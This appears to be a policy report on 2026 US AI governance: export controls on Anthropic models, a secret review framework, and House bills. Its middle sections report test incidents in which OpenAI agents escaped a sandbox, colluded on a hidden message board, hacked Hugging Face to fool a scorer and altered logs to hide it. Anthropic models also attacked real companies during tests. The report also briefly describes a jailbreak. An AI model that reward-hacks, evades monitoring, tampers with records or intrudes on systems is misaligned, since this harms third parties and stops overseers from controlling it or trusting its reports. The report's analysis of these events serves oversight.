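Much of the rest of the order is about defense against hackers. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order provided no new money for any of this, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds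 for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The attorney general was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order does not mention CAISI, the body with the most experience testing models before release, and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. While agencies were carrying out the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it had reviewed, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

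### Export controls on Anthropic, and a request to OpenAI

On Friday, June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

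Anthropic announced this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

Anthropic believed the reason was a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Fable 5 was on general release, with safeguards against its use for hacking. The company said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown,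 drew on press reports and described a more serious problem. It said an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards to the model's full abilities, such as discovering unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look trivial. It said the government offered only a verbal account and put no technical evidence in the letter. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce stopped a real danger or overreacted to a routine one.

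The legal basis was also shaky. Commerce had used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. Its authority came from a 2018 statute on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found several things without precedent:

- Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology, when earlier rules had dealt with its weights (the numbers that training produces) or its source code.
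- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote access to software is not one.
- It required a license for every foreigner in the world, under a regulation that is tied to particular countries.

A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the department did not yet have that power, but accepted that the public record gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

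On June 26, Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to work on it again, but the exemption did not cover Fable 5. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models following a review of the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

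Also on June 26, a second developer limited a launch at the government's request. Mayer Brown did not name the company, which was apparently OpenAI. The company had previewed its new models to the government and was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners". It called this a "short-term step" that would lead to wider availability within weeks, and said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases.

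This was almost exactly the procedure in Trump's order, five weeks before the agencies were due to finish designing it. The company could formally have refused. But Commerce had just used export controls, imposed by a letter that arrived on a Friday evening, to take a competitor's two newest models off the market. After seeing that, any developer would think hard before declining a request, so the system was less voluntary than the order's wording suggests.

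Axios's newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which the administration shaped the industry case by case without clear rules. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that the standard Trump's Commerce Department had used, if applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments", which is close to what Trump accused Congress of wanting.

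### A framework that only its participants could read

On Monday, August 3, a White House official said that the agencies had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline, but would not say what was in it. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump's order classified the hacking benchmarks but not the framework, so people outside the companies had expected to read it. The official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

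White House staff went through the document with invited companies the next day. The chip maker Nvidia also sent people, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The public learned about the contents from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said a covered model had to be closed-source, meaning the developer keeps the model on its own systems and sells access to it. It also had to have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework did not clearly define either condition.

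During the 30 days, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. Officials from several agencies would share the reviewing. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished form. This makes sense for testing because late training and safeguards can change what a model will do, but developers would have the least time to fix any problems the reviewers found.

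Most surprisingly, the reviews excluded open models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it, run it privately and strip out its safeguards. A company can switch off a closed model within hours, as Anthropic had shown in June, but nobody can recall an open one. A review before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. The exemption is easier to defend if American open models were too weak to matter for hacking, or if a review would have pushed users towards Chinese models that no American agency could examine in advance. Officials seem to have had doubts about the exemption, since they told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

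Keeping the framework private also weakened it. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the meetings might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Foreign governments could not tell whether they would count as trusted partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

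Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disliked it for the opposite reason. He told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" that looked likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than what Biden had done. The claim that it was more arbitrary holds up better than the claim that it was more burdensome. Biden published the computing threshold in his 2023 order, so developers could work out whether they were covered, while Trump's threshold was secret. But Biden's order compelled developers to report their tests, and Trump's only invited them to submit models. Thierer's charge of licensing would be weak based on the June order alone, but it is stronger after the letter to Anthropic, which showed that Commerce was willing to keep a model off the market without any AI licensing law.

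Administration officials told the companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework. On September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration still had not published it.

### NIST's guidelines of August 7

The guidelines NIST proposed on the day of the Punchbowl interview were a separate and much milder effort. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that any organization can use to design its own assessment of an AI system, from a simple statistical model to an AI agent. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation".

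The method has four stages, and the organization begins by deciding what it wants to find out. It then picks tests, which NIST calls "events", and tools for running them. Running the tests produces data on "blocks", which correspond to the qualities the organization wants to measure. A bank with a customer-service chatbot, for instance, might care about wrong answers and leaks of account details, and would choose events that bring out each. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the aim is to replace "one-size-fits-all tests". The method is voluntary, like NIST's other guidelines, and has no passing score.

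NIST's web page dates from August 4, so the announcement was not a response to Trump's remark. That same day, White House staff were briefing companies on the framework they would not publish. NIST published its own draft online and invited comments until October 6.

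## July 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic models reach outside systems during security tests

The White House's reviews rely on tests of how well a model can hack. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own hacking tests had led to real break-ins. Developers use such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. A common format is "capture the flag", where the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To measure the model's full ability, the developer switches off the filters that block hacking in the public version. The main protection left is the "sandbox", a set of computers that is supposed to be cut off from the internet.

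### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, made the first announcement on July 16. It reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent took more than 17,000 actions and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models on its site. It had stopped the intrusion and told law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible.

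Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, and a more capable model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. It later called the more capable model an internal prototype, "never intended for public release". The models had no direct internet connection, but they got past the network restrictions by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test.

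OpenAI runs many agents at once, and these were each meant to work alone. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, dates the first message from one agent to others to May 12, during training. An internal team noticed such messages in late May, along with some forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related outage on July 5 did not know the agents were using a message board. Testing resumed after repairs that happened to erase the board, but by July 8 the agents had a new one. On July 9 an agent got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and from July 11 to 13 agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

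OpenAI said in its first statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was true but left out the delay. Three days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not realized its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement. A spokeswoman said the story had "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any. In August, OpenAI largely confirmed the story, saying that an alert on July 19 had led to an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, to ask whether the hack had affected OpenAI's data.

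The known damage was small. The security company Elastic wrote that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was test solutions in five datasets. The agents also used four accounts on four other services. But they had gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers, so they could have done far more harm. They also gained the same level of control over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

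### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On July 23 it began checking 141,006 test runs, and within a day it had found three incidents involving six of the runs. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. All three incidents occurred in tests run with Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

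In the first case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs the model attacked the real company instead and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In each run the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but this did not make it stop. Anthropic considered this the most serious of the three cases.

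Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library that programmers use. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model used that company's credentials to gain further access. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that this internet was a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

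The third model, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic and Irregular had missed them for about three months. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed them either. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23 and notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27. It did not name the victims.

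### Did both companies' models "escape containment"?

In the report that spread Trump's remark, Rozen wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "said their AI systems escaped containment during security testing". This is accurate for OpenAI, whose models broke through a barrier. But Anthropic said its models went online through an open connection and that none of them deliberately tried to escape. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had pointed out the difference on the day of the disclosure. Three days after the interview, Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) again wrote that both companies' agents "had broken out of their environments".

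Both companies' models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, but the incidents called for different remedies. Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented theirs by checking the network settings before the tests began. OpenAI had restricted the network and needed to notice when its agents got around the restrictions.

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it makes a rival look worse. When it published its account, Irregular was still investigating, and Anthropic was only discussing an outside review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The open connection also doesn't explain everything the models did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorized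 actions online.

### Loss of control, cheating or careless testing?

Researchers who had warned that people could lose control of AI saw the OpenAI incident as confirmation. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio called it a "wake-up call" in AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026). One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". By late August OpenAI was using the same phrase, and it said that current models made "loss-of-control incidents" possible.

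OpenAI didn't know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so it could not stop it. The agents kept moving through OpenAI's own networks for six days after that intrusion ended. About 1,200 agents used a message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, which investigated at OpenAI's request. Some agents altered the records of their own actions to hide their cheating. One agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized, but it went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO".

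Other agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, found that the attacking agent had only simulated the destructive commands it tried on cloud services (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. On this view, the agents were cheating on a test. AI researchers call this "reward hacking", which happens when a model that is rewarded in training for succeeding at tasks learns to get the reward in ways its trainers never intended.

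The evidence about motive supports Woodward. Of ExploitGym's 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems discussed on the message board. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents are usually said to have broken in to steal the answers, but by then they could already produce an answer to any problem without solving it properly. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

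But an agent can be out of control even if it is only trying to get a high test score. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" was fair if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

Others blamed OpenAI's carelessness. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that switching off safeguards was "a human decision". The writer Cal Newport called the real issue "OpenAI's sloppiness", since ExploitGym focuses on getting around restrictions. OpenAI's later findings support this criticism. The company had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimated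 that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Newport went too far in concluding that "nothing fundamentally surprising or scary happened". About two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, he described one AI system carrying out one odd plan. But hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately had divided up an attack among themselves and covered their tracks.

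John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell who was suspicious of the publicity, told AP that stories about dangerous models help OpenAI raise money because investors take them as a sign that the models are powerful. That incentive may have influenced OpenAI's choice of words, but Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

The best explanation of the OpenAI incident is that the agents were trying to raise their score, and weak monitoring let this grow into a real but temporary loss of control. Carelessness played a larger part in the Anthropic cases. The company called them closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. That is reasonable for a model that had been given false information about where it was, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a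 company after recognizing that it was real. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 had also fallen short. Its newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

### What officials did before August 7

The White House's first response was mild. On July 23 an official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). House members proposed two bills the same day, including the FRONTIER Act.

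Trump spoke about it in the Oval Office the following week. *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reported his answer on July 29: "We're looking at controls." He added that the United States had to be "careful in both ways", because too many restrictions could put it behind China. He said of the people running the companies, "I don't want to restrict them from doing great work here." Trump was therefore at least willing to talk about controls nine days before the Punchbowl interview came out. His complaint about Congress may have been as much about who would write the controls as about the controls themselves.

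The first formal request from the House was bipartisan. On July 31, Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity panel, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. They did not call for new rules, but wrote that they were concerned OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

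Fifteen state attorneys general, including Ken Paxton of Texas and James Uthmeier of Florida, were much harsher. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* identified them as Republicans. In an August 3 letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve records and protect whistleblowers, and demanded that OpenAI stop tests of this kind until it could show that it ran them safely. They relied on press reports and the companies' accounts, and did not mention Anthropic, which had disclosed its own incidents four days earlier.

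The attorneys general said OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Trump's March framework would have let states keep their general consumer laws, so his plan for federal preemption would not necessarily have stopped the attorneys general. Their demand to halt the tests fits less well with his policy, because his June order relies on measuring how well models can hack.

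On August 4, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, made the administration's case against regulation at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and be "enormously harmful to the industry". His comments were close to what Trump told Punchbowl News, which makes it more likely that Trump's remark reflected a view his staff shared.

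### The case for outside checks, and the reply

In response to the OpenAI disclosure, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for laws requiring independent testing and reports of security incidents. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies how AI agents behave, told Reuters that competing companies would not invest enough in security on their own. "There has to be government oversight," he said, "because it won't happen otherwise."

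The incidents gave both men good evidence. OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and Anthropic did not detect its own cases for months. The public also depended on the companies to explain what had gone wrong. The day before Trump's interview came out, Fortune (2026) reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he had personally asked OpenAI to release redacted logs of its agents' actions. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts but asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, which left out the warning signs in May and the slow response after the attack. Rep. Greg Casar told OpenAI in September that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation, according to his office (2026).

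A second case strengthened the argument for mandatory reporting. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not confirmed its agents' attack on a wiki until Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Even the Hugging Face attack probably fell outside California's narrow reporting duty, unless the altered records counted as deceiving OpenAI under the law.

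The incidents give less support to testing models before release. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, cited the attack in support of his proposal to make companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA before releasing them. But the model that drove the attack was never going to be released, so neither Warner's proposal nor Trump's voluntary review would have covered it. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal testing might have discovered that nobody was monitoring these runs, but a yearly audit could easily have come at the wrong time.

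Cairncross answered that rules would be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government finished writing them. He preferred a flexible system for sharing information between companies and agencies. The risk of obsolescence is a good argument against a law that specifies how to build a sandbox, because the agents at OpenAI found flaws that nobody knew existed. It is a weaker argument against a duty to report break-ins, which would not go out of date when the models improved.

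Opponents also argued that controls would only hamper American companies while powerful Chinese models remained free to download, an argument The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as common in the technology industry. Hugging Face's experience partly supports this. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial American models, the safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Ogles and Ramirez raised the same problem in their letter. But this is a reason to design safeguards that can distinguish defenders from attackers. Audits and incident reports would not stop anyone from using a model. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also said that companies were choosing Chinese models mainly because they were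 cheap and easy to adapt.

The companies' conduct gives some support for leaving them alone. Both published detailed accounts and tightened their testing. OpenAI had also described a smaller case on July 20, in which a model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic reviewed its records although none of its victims had complained. But it did so because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had linked its agents to that attack only after Hugging Face reported it.

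## June to August 2026: the AI bills before Congress

When Trump spoke to Punchbowl News, members of Congress had at least four competing plans for checking on frontier developers. Each would put a different department in charge: Commerce, Homeland Security, Energy, or Defense through the NSA. The most detailed plan came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They published a long draft in June and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, a week after Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems.

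### The 269-page draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews. It was a discussion draft, which members publish for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported the release. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft included text from a dozen existing bills.

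Most of the draft had nothing to do with frontier models, which helps explain its length. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists job forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI, a requirement that employers disclose AI's part in mass layoffs, grants for teaching about AI in schools, and a study of liquid cooling in data centers.

The draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to check on them twice a year. Frontier developers would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident. The draft would also protect employees who report violations, write CAISI into law and give it $100 million a year, and override state laws on AI development for three years.

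Zweifel-Keegan reported in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, that the White House was rumored in Washington to have worked with Obernolte on the draft's priorities. If the rumor was true, Trump may have been complaining two months later about legislation his own staff had helped shape. But the draft only partly matched the White House's wishes. It would override state laws and give no agency a veto over new models, but it relied on compulsory audits under federal supervision, whereas the March framework had favored existing agencies and industry-led standards.

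### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. They kept most of the frontier rules and dropped the rest of the draft, including its whistleblower protections. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), Indiana Republican Erin Houchin cited the OpenAI incident as the kind that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

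The bill, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same computing threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, and counts any later fine-tuning towards it. A company that trains a model above the threshold, or starts to, is a frontier developer regardless of its revenue. Two higher tiers carry more duties:

- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
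- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Both tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. The $500 million threshold is in the June draft and the state laws, but not in this bill. A developer must pass both tests to enter a tier, so a company with no revenue stays at the bottom no matter how much it spends.

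The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation, which would spare smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, but it could not lower them to cover dangerous models that need less computation.

The bill defines "catastrophic risk" much as the states do, with the same thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage. It also counts help with cyber weapons. It excludes information that is already public and drops in a company's share price. The definition wouldn't cover bad medical advice to one patient or mass unemployment.

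Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act has a standard for how safe a model must be, though a loose one. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass if its expected benefits were worth more than that. But nobody knows how to estimate that probability, and two competent reviewers' estimates could differ by a factor of 100.

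### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering how they test for dangerous abilities, protect their models from theft, respond to incidents, and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Developers write these rules themselves under the state laws, but under the Act a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department would write regulations setting minimum requirements. This conflicts with the White House's March advice against creating a "new federal rulemaking body" if an extra official in an existing department counts as one.

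Summaries differ on whether the audits are annual or twice-yearly because they describe different checks. Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organization, which would report at least every six months. The June draft would have required twice-yearly checks of all large developers.

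The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explained that the yearly audit covers only compliance, while the licensed organization judges whether the safety practices are adequate. If a company promised to test once a year whether its AI could help someone make bioweapons, and did so, it would pass the audit. The licensed organization could still find that yearly testing was not enough.

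After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verification organization would have seven days to respond. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time, including after a serious incident. The bill would fine a developer for refusing to hire the organization, give it access or answer its reports, but it sets no fine for a bad assessment. Commerce could require some corrections through its regulations.

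Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first license to hire a licensed assessor. If Commerce and the developers used all of that time, no developer would have an assessor under contract until at least a year and a half after the bill became law.

Frontier developers in every tier would have to report a "critical safety incident" to Commerce within 72 hours. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Incidents include the theft of a model's weights, deception that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and catastrophic harm. "Loss of control" of a model also counts, even if no one is hurt. On an ordinary reading, this would cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which probably fell outside California's law.

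The reporting duty might not have made the news public any sooner. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and announced it the next day, well within the limit. If the agents' unauthorized internet use, which an OpenAI team noticed in late May, had counted as loss of control, the Commerce Department would have heard about the problem some six weeks before the attack. The public still would not have known, because the reports are confidential.

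Large developers would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Those summaries could have covered OpenAI's prototype, which the company never planned to release.

### How the fines add up

Obernolte's office described the fines in the June draft as up to $1 million "per day", while Zweifel-Keegan described them as up to $1 million per violation, per day. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets the limit at $1 million per violation and counts each day that a violation continues as a separate violation. Three violations lasting 30 days each could lead to $90 million in fines, three times what a flat daily limit would allow. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $3 million for each violation after the first.

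The US attorney general and any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could sue to collect these penalties. A court could impose much less than the maximum. A large developer that failed to register with the Commerce Department would pay a separate penalty of $10,000 a day.

### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover training and internal use as well as public release, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model. The published summary of the June draft mentions no such power.

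The Secretary would start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate. The developer could then demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

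Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a court considered whether the government's facts were correct.

Still, the procedure is fairer than what happened to Anthropic in June, when a letter from Commerce led it to switch off two models. The bill would require the Secretary to explain the basis for an order, state what would end it, and send Congress a copy within three days. It would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might not have stopped the June letter, because Commerce could have cited a different ground, such as worry about foreign intelligence services. But it would take away some of the freedom to improvise that Trump's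 officials used that month.

### What three developers would owe

The following developers are invented, and the money figures are totals for the previous 36 months.

| | Leading lab | Start-up | University team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60 billion | $10 million | None |
| AI development spending | $50 billion | $2 billion | $5 million |
| Largest training run | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | 10^24 operations |
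| Tier | Very large | Frontier developer only | Not covered |
| Public report with each new model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subject to emergency orders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published safety framework | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Registration and fee | Yes | No | No |
| Regular summaries of internal risks | Yes | No | No |
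| Licensed verifier, reporting at least every six months | Yes | No | No |

The start-up has spent twice what the large tier requires, but its revenue is too low for that tier. It would owe the public report only once it made its model available to others. If its revenue passed $50 million, it would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor within 90 days or within a year of the law's enactment, whichever was later. The June draft set that revenue threshold at $500 million.

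The university team has no duties under the bill because its model used a hundredth of the threshold. The bill has no exemption for academic work, so a university that crossed the threshold would have the same duties as the start-up. It is unclear whether a team that downloads and fine-tunes a frontier model would count as a frontier developer, because the definition of a frontier model counts the original training run, which someone else paid for. The sponsors probably did not mean to cover a graduate student who does this, but the wording could be read that way.

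### Which state laws would go

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. The word "new" could cause legal disputes because California's obligations were already in force.

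Under the FRONTIER Act, states could still apply their general laws to AI companies, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies. Its ban on state laws is narrower than the one in the June draft, which would have overridden any state law specifically about developing AI models. But the act's ban would be permanent, while the draft's would have expired after three years. The act would override the three state laws that most affect frontier developers, as Trump wants, but it would not include the protection he wanted in March for developers whose models other people use to break the law.

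The timing favors large developers. The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but they would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. They could go most of that year without any state or federal requirement to publish a framework.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to cut off users' access to a powerful AI system or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports maximum fines of $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order.

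The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The department would have to revisit these definitions within 90 days. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill exempts academic and noncommercial use.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, a 2026 press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presented the bill as a response to the OpenAI attack, but the bill's text makes that doubtful. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. A lawyer could reply that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the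 bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company that wanted to avoid reporting would rely on that phrase. The text is also dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement, so its drafters probably did not have the attack in mind.

A shutdown button would also have been little help in July, because OpenAI didn't know that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. It would be more useful for stopping a model that many customers were already using. Anthropic had shut down such a model in June, but no federal law required it to be able to.

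The two House bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce the sole power to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a similar power.

### Warner's bill and the rest of the Senate

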